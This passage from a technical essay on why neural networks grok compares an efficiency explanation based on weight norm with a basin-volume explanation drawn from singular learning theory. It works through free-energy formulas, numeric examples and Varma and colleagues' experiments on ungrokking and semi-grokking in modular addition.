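Volume doesn't always favour solutions that generalise, even where training works well. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple family of matrix models that random solutions generalise no better than chance when the model is wide enough, although gradient descent can still do well. In the linear case, they proved that making the model deeper improves how well random solutions generalise.

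Scherlis and Belrose separate the role of volume from the role of training with an identity. For two regions A and B that both have low training loss,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, and volume is the probability of drawing a starting point there. Density is P divided by volume, so it measures how strongly training favours a region beyond its size. Under the posterior claim, the density term is zero whenever A and B have the same training loss. Scherlis and Belrose also propose a weaker hypothesis, that the volume term is larger than the density term. If A has 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of B, and B has 10²⁰ times the density of A, training is still 10⁸⁰ times as likely to end in A as in B.

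The size of a single basin can differ from the total volume of solutions that behave the same way. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that generalising minima may each be small as long as there are many of them. Finding a network in a small basin is therefore not evidence against the claim that most of the zero-loss set generalises.

### Whether volume is a cause at all

Pakman and colleagues regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, and call it "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Whether a parameter setting generalises depends on the examples used to test it, so the training set alone doesn't determine which part of the zero-loss set counts as generalising. Two tasks could share a training set but differ on all other inputs, and the region that generalises on one would fail on the other. P(f) doesn't depend on the choice of task.

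The objection is persuasive against the claim about the zero-loss set when that claim is used as an explanation. "Networks generalise because most solutions generalise" doesn't explain why most solutions generalise. That explanation has to come from the architecture's bias towards simple functions and the simplicity of the true rule. But the objection doesn't count against the claims about training. Whether gradient descent ends up in regions in proportion to their size is a separate question from why some regions are large, and the answer could be no. Pakman and colleagues themselves go on to measure volumes and compare them with the results of training.

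### The local learning coefficient

P(f) adds up all the settings that compute a function, wherever they are. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings fit equally well, looks at the surroundings of one solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε. As ε gets smaller,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

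sometimes with an extra factor that grows like a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two simple examples. If the loss is w², the settings with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Each parameter in an ordinary bowl adds 1/2, so a bowl with d parameters has λ = d/2. If the loss is a²b², it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the solutions form a cross, and λ is only 1/2 even though there are two parameters. When both parameters range from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.0001, the settings with loss below ε cover 5.6% of the square for a²b², compared with 0.008% for the bowl a² + b².

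In smooth cases, λ is half the number of directions in which a small step changes the loss. In neural networks, many directions leave the loss unchanged. For example, if all the weights out of a neuron are zero, the weights into it can take any value without affecting the output. A smooth change of coordinates doesn't change λ, as Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. This is an advantage over volume, which does depend on the coordinates. Volume can also be infinite under a uniform measure, for instance when some input pixels are always blank and their weights never matter. This is one reason Scherlis and Belrose prefer a Gaussian measure.

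### Free energy and how solutions trade places

With n training examples and an average loss of L per example, the posterior weights each setting by exp(−nL). Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the solution's contribute almost nothing. The ones that matter have a volume of about V(1/n) = c n^(−λ), so the total weight around the solution is about exp(−nL) × c n^(−λ). The free energy F is minus the logarithm of that:

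F ≈ nL + λ log n − log c

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability around it. Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula for Bayesian learning and also showed that the expected test error is about λ/n. Both results assume that the loss is an analytic function of the parameters (one that equals a power series near every point) and that the model can represent the true rule exactly.

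Suppose solutions A and B both have zero loss. A has λ = 10 and constant c = 1, while B has λ = 12 and c = e¹⁰. The free energies are then 10 log n for A and 12 log n − 10 for B.

| Examples (n) | F of A | F of B | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.1 | 36.9 | B, by a factor of 9 |
| 148 | 50.0 | 50.0 | about equal |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 72.9 | A, by a factor of 45 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 100.5 | A, by a factor of 4,500 |

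The larger constant gives B the advantage on small datasets, but the gap in λ eventually outweighs it. If the constants were equal, A would be ahead from the start. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that the constant terms can compete with the others, so comparing only λ may wrongly predict which algorithm wins at realistic dataset sizes.

When the losses differ, more data can favour the solution with the higher λ. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that represents six features in two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a polygon. A pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while a hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. Ignoring the constants, the pentagon is about 130 times as probable at n = 100, the two are equally probable near n = 445, and the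 hexagon is more than 26,000 times as probable at n = 1,000.

The number n counts training examples, not training steps, and a network groks while its dataset stays the same, so a switch in the posterior as n grows doesn't explain a switch during training. Cullen and colleagues use λ to compare the memorising and generalising basins, and use the optimiser's dynamics to explain when the network moves between them. The table also assumes that both solutions still fit the data as new examples are added. A lookup table doesn't fit examples it hasn't stored, so a memorising network needs a different solution for each dataset, probably with a higher λ each time.

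### What gradient descent would have to do

For volume to determine which algorithm a network learns, gradient descent would need a bias toward larger regions, which would have to come from the random starting point or from noise during training.

Without noise, the starting point determines where training ends, so the probability of reaching a solution is exactly the prior measure of the starting points that lead to it. This probability follows the volume of the low-loss region only if larger regions also attract training from more starting points. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* argues that they should when volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, because other influences are then too weak to reverse the order. The match should get worse when the differences are smaller, and it did when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels on a handwritten-digit task. They compared the functions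 that training found with those from an approximation to random sampling. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the sampling results but only 24.3% of the training results. Training still found the functions with large volumes, but most runs ended at functions that sampling did not find.

A random draw of starting points can explain why a network generalises straight away, but it explains grokking poorly, because a network that groks reaches a memorising solution first. If the generalising region is larger, then volume did not determine which solution the network reached first, and something else must move it to the generalising solution afterwards.

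Noise could be what makes training favor larger regions. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added random noise of equal strength in every direction. Given enough time, it samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−loss/temperature), which is the Bayesian posterior at the right temperature. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives that the chance of finding the network in a particular minimum is then proportional to the posterior mass of the basin around it. But Scherlis and Belrose describe the number of steps needed to reach this distribution in a deep network as unrealistic.

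Noise might have a useful effect much sooner, by moving a network along the zero-loss set. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied what happens when the steps become very small. One case of his two-parameter example is the loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the x-axis and 1/4 on the y-axis. If the network starts on the x-axis, noise keeps moving y away from zero. The resulting loss is higher where x is larger, so on average the gradient pushes x towards zero. Larsson calculates the average push as 2/x, so it gets stronger as x shrinks. The network ends up on the y-axis, where λ is lower, and stays there.

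This resembles the slide along the zero-loss set under weight decay, except that noise drives the network towards wider regions instead of smaller norms. Larsson finds that weight decay adds its own pull along the set, so both forces can act at once. His results describe the expected motion in the limit, but he doesn't prove that the network's path converges to it. The results also require noise of equal strength in every direction and an analytic loss, which ReLU networks don't have.

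In practice, the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) comes from estimating the gradient on small random batches, and it is stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply. Nanda and colleagues' run on addition modulo 113 had no batch noise because every step used the whole training set.

### Why the posterior claim fails inside a basin

Scherlis and Belrose use a bowl-shaped basin to show why the posterior claim is probably false for ordinary training. Suppose the bowl curves ten times as steeply in one direction as in another, and many networks start in a round Gaussian cloud centred on the bottom. Under the posterior from the loss alone, the networks' variance would be ten times as large in the shallow direction as in the steep one. But after time t, gradient descent without noise multiplies the variance in a direction with curvature h by e^(−2ht). With curvatures of 1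 and 10, the variance in the shallow direction is 66 million times that in the steep one by t = 1, and the ratio keeps growing.

Noise that is stronger in steep directions doesn't turn the cloud into the posterior, as equal noise in all directions eventually would. The basin claim avoids this problem because it depends only on how much probability ends up in each basin, not on how that probability is spread within it. This makes the claim harder to refute but gives no reason to believe it.

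*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that, for reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a modified posterior that accounts for which regions it can reach. A large region therefore has little influence if SGD can't reach it.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam partly undoes the uneven map from parameters to functions, and so should lose some of the benefit of simple functions having more volume. This prediction seems to fail for modular addition. In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry describe experiments Dmitry ran with Nina Rimsky on that task, in which Adam generalised much better than SGD. Larger learning rates also helped, even when runs with smaller rates trained for more epochs to compensate. Dmitry's favourite explanation is that a high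 learning rate magnifies SGD's batch noise, and does so more in narrow memorising regions than in wide generalising ones. That would favour wide regions even more than the uniform noise of Langevin dynamics does, but the evidence is an informal report on small networks.

### What "basin" means for a circuit

Kaarel also asked Dmitry what he meant by describing grokking as a competition between large and small basins. Dmitry replied that he used "basin" very loosely, almost as a synonym for "circuit". He meant a part of parameter space where the loss is lower because a particular circuit is active, and a larger basin was roughly a more efficient circuit. With that usage, the volume and efficiency explanations are the same, so no experiment could tell them apart. They are different explanations only if "volume" means something measurable without knowing the parameter norm.

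Kaarel raised the more serious objection that a memorising solution may not be a basin at all once the loss includes a penalty on the norm. Dmitry agreed that it need not be a local minimum. He pictures each memorised example as a small dip in the loss, about 1/n deep for n examples.

If the memorising solution isn't a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, a network can leave it by going downhill, however slowly, without noise or a larger region to attract it. If it is a minimum, plain gradient descent with small steps will stay there unless something pushes the network out. Dmitry suspected that memorising solutions could be stable even with regularisation, but his example didn't work, and he remained unsure whether small-step training gets stuck for good or is just extremely slow.

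## Where the two arguments agree and where their predictions differ

The efficiency explanation ranks solutions by parameter norm, and the volume explanation ranks them by basin volume. The two overlap when volume is measured under a Gaussian centered at zero, because this Gaussian gives more weight to small parameters.

### A squared-norm penalty is a Gaussian prior

Suppose each of the N parameters comes independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The density at θ is a product of N bell curves, and its negative logarithm is

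−log ρ(θ) = ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) + N log(√(2π)σ)

The second term is the same for every θ, so the penalty (α/2)‖θ‖² equals minus the logarithm of a Gaussian prior with α = 1/σ², up to a constant. Stronger weight decay corresponds to a narrower Gaussian. The relation α = 1/σ² holds when the loss is summed over the training set. If the loss is averaged over n examples, as in Varma and colleagues' formula, then α = 1/(nσ²), so adding data at a fixed α makes the implied Gaussian narrower.

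Minimising the loss plus the weight decay penalty finds the point where the posterior density is highest. Volume here is the density integrated over a whole region, so a narrow peak can be higher than a broad one and still contain less probability.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* contains an approximate formula with both quantities in it. For a single minimum θ*, the total posterior weight of the surrounding basin is about exp(−F), with

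F = C(θ*) + ½ Σᵢ log(hᵢ/α)

Here C is the total loss plus the penalty, and the hᵢ are the curvatures of C in its N principal directions. Training with weight decay minimises the first term. The second term adds a positive amount for each direction in which the data constrain the parameters more tightly than the prior alone does. If the data don't constrain a direction at all, its curvature comes only from the penalty, so hᵢ = α and that direction adds nothing.

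*On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) accepts the Gaussian reading of weight decay for plain stochastic gradient descent but disputes that it explains why weight decay works so well in deep learning. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that this reading fails for decoupled decay, which most grokking experiments use. At best, decoupled decay corresponds to a Gaussian with a different width for each parameter.

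### What a solution costs

A simplified solution makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose it works as long as k of its parameters stay within ε of particular values, while the other N − k can take any value at all. For one of the k parameters, with target value θᵢ*, the chance that a random draw lands in the right window is roughly the window's length times the density there:

2ε × exp(−θᵢ*²/(2σ²)) / (√(2π)σ)

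Multiplying these chances together and taking minus the logarithm gives the cost of the solution:

cost = ‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) + k log(√(2π)σ/(2ε))

The norm here covers only the k fixed parameters. The free parameters take acceptable values with probability 1, so they add nothing to c, the negative log of the probability that a random draw gives the solution. That probability is therefore e^(−c). The formula assumes that the density barely changes across a window.

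The first term is the norm penalty again, and the second measures how precisely the weights must be specified. Scherlis and Belrose's description length for real networks combines the same two terms.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and two solutions fit the training data equally well. The generalising solution has k = 10 and a squared norm of 30, and the memorising solution has k = 20 and a squared norm of 20. The memorising solution has the smaller norm, but the generalising one leaves more parameters free.

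| σ | Generalising (norm + precision) | Memorising (norm + precision) | Larger volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 + 48.3 = 63.3 | 10.0 + 96.6 = 106.6 | Generalising, by a factor of about 10¹⁹ |
| 0.36 | 114.5 + 38.2 = 152.6 | 76.3 + 76.3 = 152.6 | About equal |
| 0.2 | 375.0 + 32.2 = 407.2 | 250.0 + 64.4 = 314.4 | Memorising, by a factor of about 10⁴⁰ |

At σ = 1 the number of fixed parameters decides, and at σ = 0.2 the norm does. A pure norm criterion would choose the memorising solution in every row. (The example sets the two criteria against each other on purpose. When the generalising solution has both the smaller norm and fewer fixed parameters, it wins at every σ that is well above ε.)

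The reversal happens because σ determines how strongly fixing a parameter affects basin volume compared with increasing the squared norm. Fixing one more parameter reduces the volume as much as adding 2σ² log(√(2π)σ/(2ε)) to the squared norm, an amount that is 9.7 at σ = 1 but only 0.26 at σ = 0.2. The generalising solution has 10 more units of squared norm and 10 fewer fixed parameters, so the two solutions have equal basin volumes when this amount is 1.

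The tolerance ε matters much less, since it appears only inside a logarithm. Making the windows ten times narrower moves the crossover from 0.36 to 0.29. More data also narrow the windows, typically in proportion to 1/√n, which adds a term of (k/2) log n. This is the λ log n term of the free-energy formula, with λ = k/2. The norm term doesn't grow with n, so it is part of that formula's constant. The local learning coefficient λ therefore contains no information about the norm, and two solutions with the same coefficient can have squared norms of 20 and 2,000.

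### Noise moves the balance

Basin volume would affect which algorithm a network learns if training followed Langevin dynamics for long enough. If the loss C includes a norm penalty, the final distribution over weights is proportional to exp(−C/T), where T is the temperature, or noise strength. Dividing C by T divides the norm term, the curvatures and α by T. The precision term doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of the curvatures to α.

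The σ = 1 row of the table is the case T = 1. At other temperatures the totals are 15/T + 48.3 for the generalising solution and 10/T + 96.6 for the memorising one, so the generalising solution is more probable only when T is above about 0.10. Weight decay without noise is the limit T → 0, where only the norm matters. In this setting, the circuit-efficiency explanation describes the low-temperature end of the scale, and the basin-volume explanation describes the high-temperature end, where the volume term dominates.

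It is hard to say where on this scale a real network lies. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a companion to the norm-separation paper, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with about 88,000 weights on addition modulo 59. The starting weights had a scale of roughly 0.06 to 0.13, depending on the layer, and the norm was about 55 when the network generalised. If the Gaussian is the starting distribution, the norm term is between about 90,000 and 390,000. The precision term would be of similar size if most of the weights had to be fixed precisely enough to add a few units each. This rough estimate gives no reason to ignore either term.

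### Learning addition from 1 + 1 = 2

*The Geometry of Grokking* contains an even simpler model than the one with three weights. It has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. The point (1, 1) is true addition and gives 7 for 3 + 4, while (0, 2) gives 8.

The loss is equally flat at every point on the line. It depends only on w₁ + w₂, so every slice across the line is the same, and the local learning coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on the line. Under a uniform measure, a stretch of the line near (0, 2) has as much volume around it as an equally long stretch near (1, 1).

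Weight decay does distinguish between them, because (0, 2) has a squared norm of 4 and (1, 1) has a squared norm of 2. With the penalty (α/2)(w₁² + w₂²) and very small steps, the sum and the difference of the weights evolve separately:

- The sum approaches 8/(4 + α), which is just under 2, and the remaining gap shrinks as e^(−(4+α)t).
- The difference w₁ − w₂ shrinks as e^(−αt).

The paper's runs start at (−1, 1), where the sum is 0 and the difference is −2. At the weakest of its three decay strengths (α = 0.02 in this notation), the sum settles about 200 times as fast as the difference. The weights therefore go to about (0, 2) first and then move along the line towards (1, 1), stopping at (0.995, 0.995). In the runs, the training loss became very low within about 10 steps, while the test loss took a few hundred.

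Without weight decay, gradient descent carries every starting point straight to the nearest point on the line, so (−1, 1) goes to (0, 2) and stays there. If the starting points come from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the end points also follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ along the line, centred on (1, 1). Gaussian volume is distributed along the line in exactly the same way, so plain gradient descent in this model samples solutions in proportion to their volume, as the volume explanation requires. The solutions it finds usually get addition wrong, with an average squared error of σ² on test inputs from a standard Gaussian.

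The point (1, 1) is the best under both Gaussian volume and weight decay. But weight decay takes the network there, while sampling by volume only makes points near it more likely than points far away. This difference disappears as σ approaches zero. Langevin noise without weight decay would not take the network to (1, 1) either, because no part of the line is wider than any other and the weights would wander along it.

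Weight decay's success here also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we write w₁ = 2u and apply the decay to u and w₂, the model can compute the same functions as before, but the smallest norm on the line is now at u = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4. This gives w₁ = 1.6, and the model's answer to 3 + 4 becomes 6.4.

### Why norm and flatness often go together

Adding a second layer links small norm to flatness. A network with weights u and v that computes uvx and must output 1 when x = 1 has loss (uv − 1)², which is zero along the curve uv = 1. The curvature of the loss across that curve is 2(u² + v²), or twice the squared norm. It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 32 at (4, 1/4), so the low-loss valley is just over a third as wide at the second point. The solutions with the smallest norm are also the flattest, so weight decay and a preference for wide regions would push the network in the same direction.

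All the points on this curve compute the same function, so the example doesn't bear directly on generalisation. It suggests why norm and sharpness may fall together in a deeper network, but not which of them matters. They don't always fall together. Cullen and colleagues found that after their networks grokked, the total curvature began to rise while the local learning coefficient kept falling. They attribute this to weight decay, which they think simplifies the network's internal representation but sharpens the directions still in use.

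There is a deeper similarity between the explanations, since both try to derive a preference for simple functions from something measurable about the parameters. Musat proves a result of this kind for norms. He considers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, with weights restricted to multiples of a fixed step δ. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function, then for complex functions the smallest squared norm that computes it is close to

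δ² K / log₂ K

For K = 1,000,000, this is equivalent to about 50,000 weights of size δ, with all the others at zero.

The corresponding claim about volume seems to fail for these networks. Musat draws each weight independently from the same distribution and lets the network's width grow without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat calls these results partial and cites earlier positive findings for ordinary networks without loops. His theorem is also about the best possible solution, which training may not find.

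In his construction, most of the information about the program lies in *which* weights are zero. This probably explains the difference, because a zero weight adds nothing to the norm, but a random draw still has to set that weight to zero.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

In the predictions below, "smallest norm" means the smallest norm at which the right answer has a given lead over the wrong ones, and "volume" means Gaussian volume.

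**Dataset size.** A crude version of the volume argument predicts a critical dataset size, as Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument does, so observing one doesn't favour either account. For addition modulo 113, an arbitrary answer is right with probability 1/113, so each memorised example lowers the log of the fraction of parameter space that the memorising solution occupies by log 113, or about 4.7. If the log of the generalising solution's fraction is fixed at −4,700, the generalising solution becomes the larger one at about 1,000 examples. The real figure would differ because random networks don't guess independently on each example.

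Dataset size may also affect how well the volume account works. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. The volume account could therefore fail a test on a small dataset but pass the same test on a larger one.

**Strength of weight decay.** The efficiency account predicts that changing the weight decay strength, α, changes the delay but not the critical dataset size, if both circuits' logits scale with the norm in the same way. The volume account's prediction depends on what the Gaussian represents. If α sets its width, the critical size will usually change, because α affects how much norm counts relative to precision. If the Gaussian is instead the distribution of starting weights, changing α does not affect the volumes. A critical size that does not change with α is therefore compatible with both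 the efficiency account and the starting-weights version of the volume account.

Removing weight decay takes away the efficiency account's only stated reason to prefer the generalising circuit, while differences in volume remain. Varma and colleagues call the dependence on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent also regularises, adding to the effect of weight decay. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, one of the papers they cite for this, argues that noise drives training towards broad minima. That would make part of the regularisation they propose a volume effect. Gradient descent on cross-entropy may also favour a large lead for a given norm even without decay, which would be an efficiency effect.

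The efficiency account allows for grokking even when the weight norm is held fixed, because at any given norm the more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and so a lower loss. The switch to that circuit should be slower at large norms, where the logits are already large and there is little loss left to remove.

On the volume account, the norm still matters when it is held constant. If a network has a large number of parameters N and a norm of r, a random choice of parameters with that norm looks almost like a draw from a Gaussian with σ = r/√N. A larger r therefore has the same effect as a larger σ, which is to make the number of fixed parameters matter more. Truong and colleagues found that their networks grokked at every norm they tested, but took longer at larger norms. This contradicts the idea that a network must reach one particular norm to generalise, but neither account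 depends on that idea.

The efficiency account works without gradient noise. If noise moves a network from the memorising region to the generalising one, full-batch training with small steps should leave it stuck. Truong and colleagues trained on the full batch, as Nanda and colleagues did, and their networks still grokked, so batch noise isn't necessary for grokking when weight decay is present.

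Weight decay and the noise from small-batch training may partly substitute for each other. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 handwritten digits. Without a penalty on the weight norm, batches of 30 images gave better test accuracy than full-batch training. With the penalty, the gap shrank considerably, although full-batch training took longer. An experiment that compares noisy with deterministic training therefore needs to control weight decay.

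Idle parameters, which neither solution uses, don't affect the norm each solution requires or the ratio of the solutions' Gaussian volumes. Weight decay shrinks these parameters to zero, whereas volume sampling leaves them with their usual spread. If the network in the worked example had 1,000 parameters in all and σ = 1, volume samples of the two solutions would have average squared norms of about 1,020 and 1,000, with nearly all of each total coming from idle parameters. Measuring the norm of the whole network could therefore easily hide the difference between the circuits.

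A better test is to add parameters that must stay near zero in one solution but can vary freely in the other. If ten such parameters had to stay near zero in the worked example's generalising solution, its norm wouldn't change, but at σ = 1 its cost would rise from 63 to 112, above the memorising solution's 107. Widening a network is a less clean test because the new neurons may not be idle. All of Cullen and colleagues' networks eventually generalised, whatever their width, but the final local learning coefficient grew in proportion to the width. They conclude that a wide network isn't just a small one with redundant neurons added.

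**Rescaled coordinates.** In the two-weight model, doubling one coordinate made weight decay choose the wrong function. Curvature also depends on the coordinates, which is a common objection to explanations based on flatness. Smith and Le reply that anyone who rescales a parameter must also rescale its prior, or the model itself has changed. The two changes then cancel in the ratio hᵢ/α. Gaussian volume also stays the same if the starting distribution is rescaled with the coordinates, but it can change if an experimenter keeps the old σ.

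| What one changes | Efficiency account | Volume account | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | The generalising circuit wins above a critical size | The generalising region is larger above a critical size | No |
| Strength of weight decay | Same critical size; weaker decay means a longer delay | Critical size moves if decay sets the Gaussian's width, but not if the starting distribution does | Partly; only a moving critical size would be informative |
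| Weight decay removed | No preference for the generalising circuit unless something else rewards efficiency | Larger regions keep their advantage | Yes, if one can rule out other pressure towards efficiency |
| Norm held fixed | Grokking is still possible, but slower at large norms | Grokking is still possible; no prediction about the delay from volume alone | No; it tests whether a particular norm is necessary |
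| Full-batch training instead of noisy batches | The same circuit wins | No late switch if noise is what drives it | Yes, for the version of volume that relies on noise |
| Idle extra parameters | No effect, even if one solution must hold them at zero | No effect if both solutions leave them free; a solution that must hold them at zero loses volume | Yes, if only one solution must hold them at zero |
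| Rescaled coordinates, same decay on the new ones | A different solution can win | No change if the starting distribution is rescaled to match | Yes, with a matching starting distribution |

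## Experiments that change the amount of training data

According to the efficiency theory, a memorising circuit needs more parameter norm with each additional example it stores, while a generalising circuit needs the same norm however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions of this theory on addition modulo 113 by changing how many of the 12,769 sums a one-layer transformer trained on. They used full-batch AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, except where they varied the decay.

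### How much norm each circuit needs

To compare the two kinds of circuit, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of them. To get networks that only memorised, they replaced the answers in the training set with random ones, which left no rule to find, and attributed the network's whole norm to memorisation. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits.

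Researchers trained many memorising and generalising networks with different random initialisations, dataset sizes and strengths of weight decay, then sorted them into six bands by the logit of the correct answer. Within a band, memorising networks had larger parameter norms when they had memorised more examples. The norms of generalising networks stayed flat as the dataset grew. Both results match the prediction of the circuit efficiency explanation.

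Results varied widely between random initialisations. Among the generalising networks, a larger norm seemed to go with a larger logit only when Varma and colleagues compared runs with the same initialisation and dataset. They suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others, and that the initialisation determines which set a network learns. Memorising networks varied even more, and the best of them were more efficient than some generalising ones.

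The measurement also uses the logit of the right answer, whereas the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds those of the wrong answers. The theory does not predict the specific dataset size at which the two circuits should be equally efficient, as Varma acknowledged in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024).

### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues tested for ungrokking, the predicted return to memorising when the training set is smaller than the critical size. They first trained networks to answer all 12,769 sums correctly, then continued training them on a small random subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples (3% to 12% of the table), with ten random starts for each.

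With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the omitted pairs collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With the largest, accuracy on the omitted pairs stayed high, and with subsets in between it settled at intermediate values. When Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay, the curves of final accuracy against subset size were nearly identical, as the theory predicts.

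Every example in the subset came from the original training set, and the network already predicted it correctly. The network therefore had nothing new to learn, unlike in the usual case where networks forget old tasks while training on new ones. Varma argued on AXRP that this rules out some other explanations of grokking. If networks grok late because good internal representations are hard to find, a network that has found them should keep them. If grokking happens when a random walk reaches a generalising solution, there is no particular reason to expect that removing examples would move the network away from it.

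Varma and colleagues then tried nine more tasks, some using modular arithmetic and others using operations on permutations. In many cases test accuracy fell below 100% on small subsets, often to nearly zero. They report that the threshold was independent of weight decay "for most datasets", a less consistent result than for addition. These runs stopped after 100,000 steps, which may explain some of the exceptions. Varma recalled in the interview that ungrokking takes longer when weight decay is weaker, though the paper doesn't include that result. A network trained with weak weight decay could therefore still have high test accuracy at the end of a run because it hadn't finished ungrokking.

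### Semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues looked for semi-grokking, in which a mixture of the two circuits generalises only partly. They trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. Grokking takes very long near the threshold, so they chose sizes slightly above their estimate of it and hoped that a few networks would by chance learn an unusually good memorising circuit or an unusually poor generalising one.

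At least six of the 200 runs ended at middling accuracy. The paper's main example reached 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before their accuracy changed again. One network with 1,532 training examples rose to about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy went to 100%. Varma and colleagues think it had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn.

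Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking. It is consistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't require it. Only 3% of the runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and some of those might have generalised fully with more time. The repeated plateaus also don't fit an explanation in which only two fixed circuits compete.

The ungrokking runs show the mixture more clearly. As the subset grew, the ratio of the trigonometric logit to the remaining logit rose steadily over six orders of magnitude, and test accuracy rose smoothly with it. The simplified model behaves the same way when κ is below 2. However, the trigonometric logit tends to overstate the generalising circuit's contribution.

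### Two different thresholds

A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to settle at 70% test accuracy. After ungrokking, networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples. These figures should agree if the critical dataset size depended only on the efficiency of the two circuits.

Varma and colleagues also found that, on the same data, a network that started as a generaliser always finished with a lower training loss than one that started from random parameters. The networks trained from scratch had therefore not found the best available solution. This suggests that ungrokking shows roughly how much data is needed for training to preserve the generalising circuit, while the result of training from scratch also depends on whether the network can find that circuit in the time available.

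The ungrokking figure is therefore the better estimate of the theory's critical size. With between about 1,000 and 2,000 training examples, a network can keep a generalising solution that it may not find by itself.

### Does volume explain these results as well?

A volume account also predicts a critical dataset size and a rising cost of memorisation, so neither result favours either explanation.

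The threshold's independence from weight decay is more informative. If weight decay sets the width of the Gaussian that defines volume, changing weight decay should usually move the threshold, but in the addition experiment the threshold didn't visibly move. A supporter of this version could reply that norm and precision happen to favour the generalising circuit from the same dataset size onwards, or that the norm term is so large that precision hardly matters. A supporter who gives the second reply more or less accepts the efficiency explanation.

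A threshold that doesn't move is compatible with a volume account based on the distribution of starting weights, but that account has trouble explaining ungrokking itself. These networks started from a generalising solution that still fitted every remaining example, rather than from randomly drawn weights. Even if memorising solutions now fill more of the space, that doesn't explain why a network would leave the generalising solution for one of them.

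Noise from random sampling of examples can't supply the reason in these runs, because full-batch training has none. Weight decay doesn't need noise to have an effect. Cullen and colleagues justify applying the Bayesian picture to training partly on the grounds that noisy gradient descent with a constant step size often resembles Langevin dynamics, but that justification doesn't cover full-batch runs like these.

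Even in full-batch training, Adam with a large learning rate sometimes produces sudden spikes in the training loss, known as slingshots, which might throw a network out of a narrow valley. In the discussion with Kaarel, Dmitry favours slingshots as the explanation of why generalisation can come long after memorisation. However, Varma and colleagues report that most of their experiments had no slingshots. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained 1,890 transformers on addition modulo 23 using plain full-batch gradient descent, without Adam or momentum, and many of them still grokked.

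The gradual change in accuracy also fits efficiency somewhat better. In the crude volume calculation for addition modulo 113, each extra example makes the memorising region 113 times smaller, so ten examples would change the odds by a factor of 10²⁰. As the dataset grows, any one network should therefore switch almost instantly from memorising to generalising, but the observed change was spread over hundreds of examples. Differences between random starts could account for some of that spread, and a volume account could treat half-memorising networks as a third region with its own volume. The simplified efficiency model, however, produces mixtures of memorising and generalising without adding a third region.

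Ungrokking is strong evidence against the idea that gradient noise and volume alone determine which algorithm the network learns in this setting. It is weaker evidence against volume in general, because all the networks had weight decay. A stronger test would take networks that grokked without weight decay and shrink their training sets. Varma agreed on AXRP that his theory predicts ungrokking there too, if some other pressure towards efficiency replaces weight decay. The experiment would need a control group that keeps training on the original dataset, because *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks without weight decay that stopped generalising after about ten million steps even though their data never changed.

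### Weight decay when training stops early

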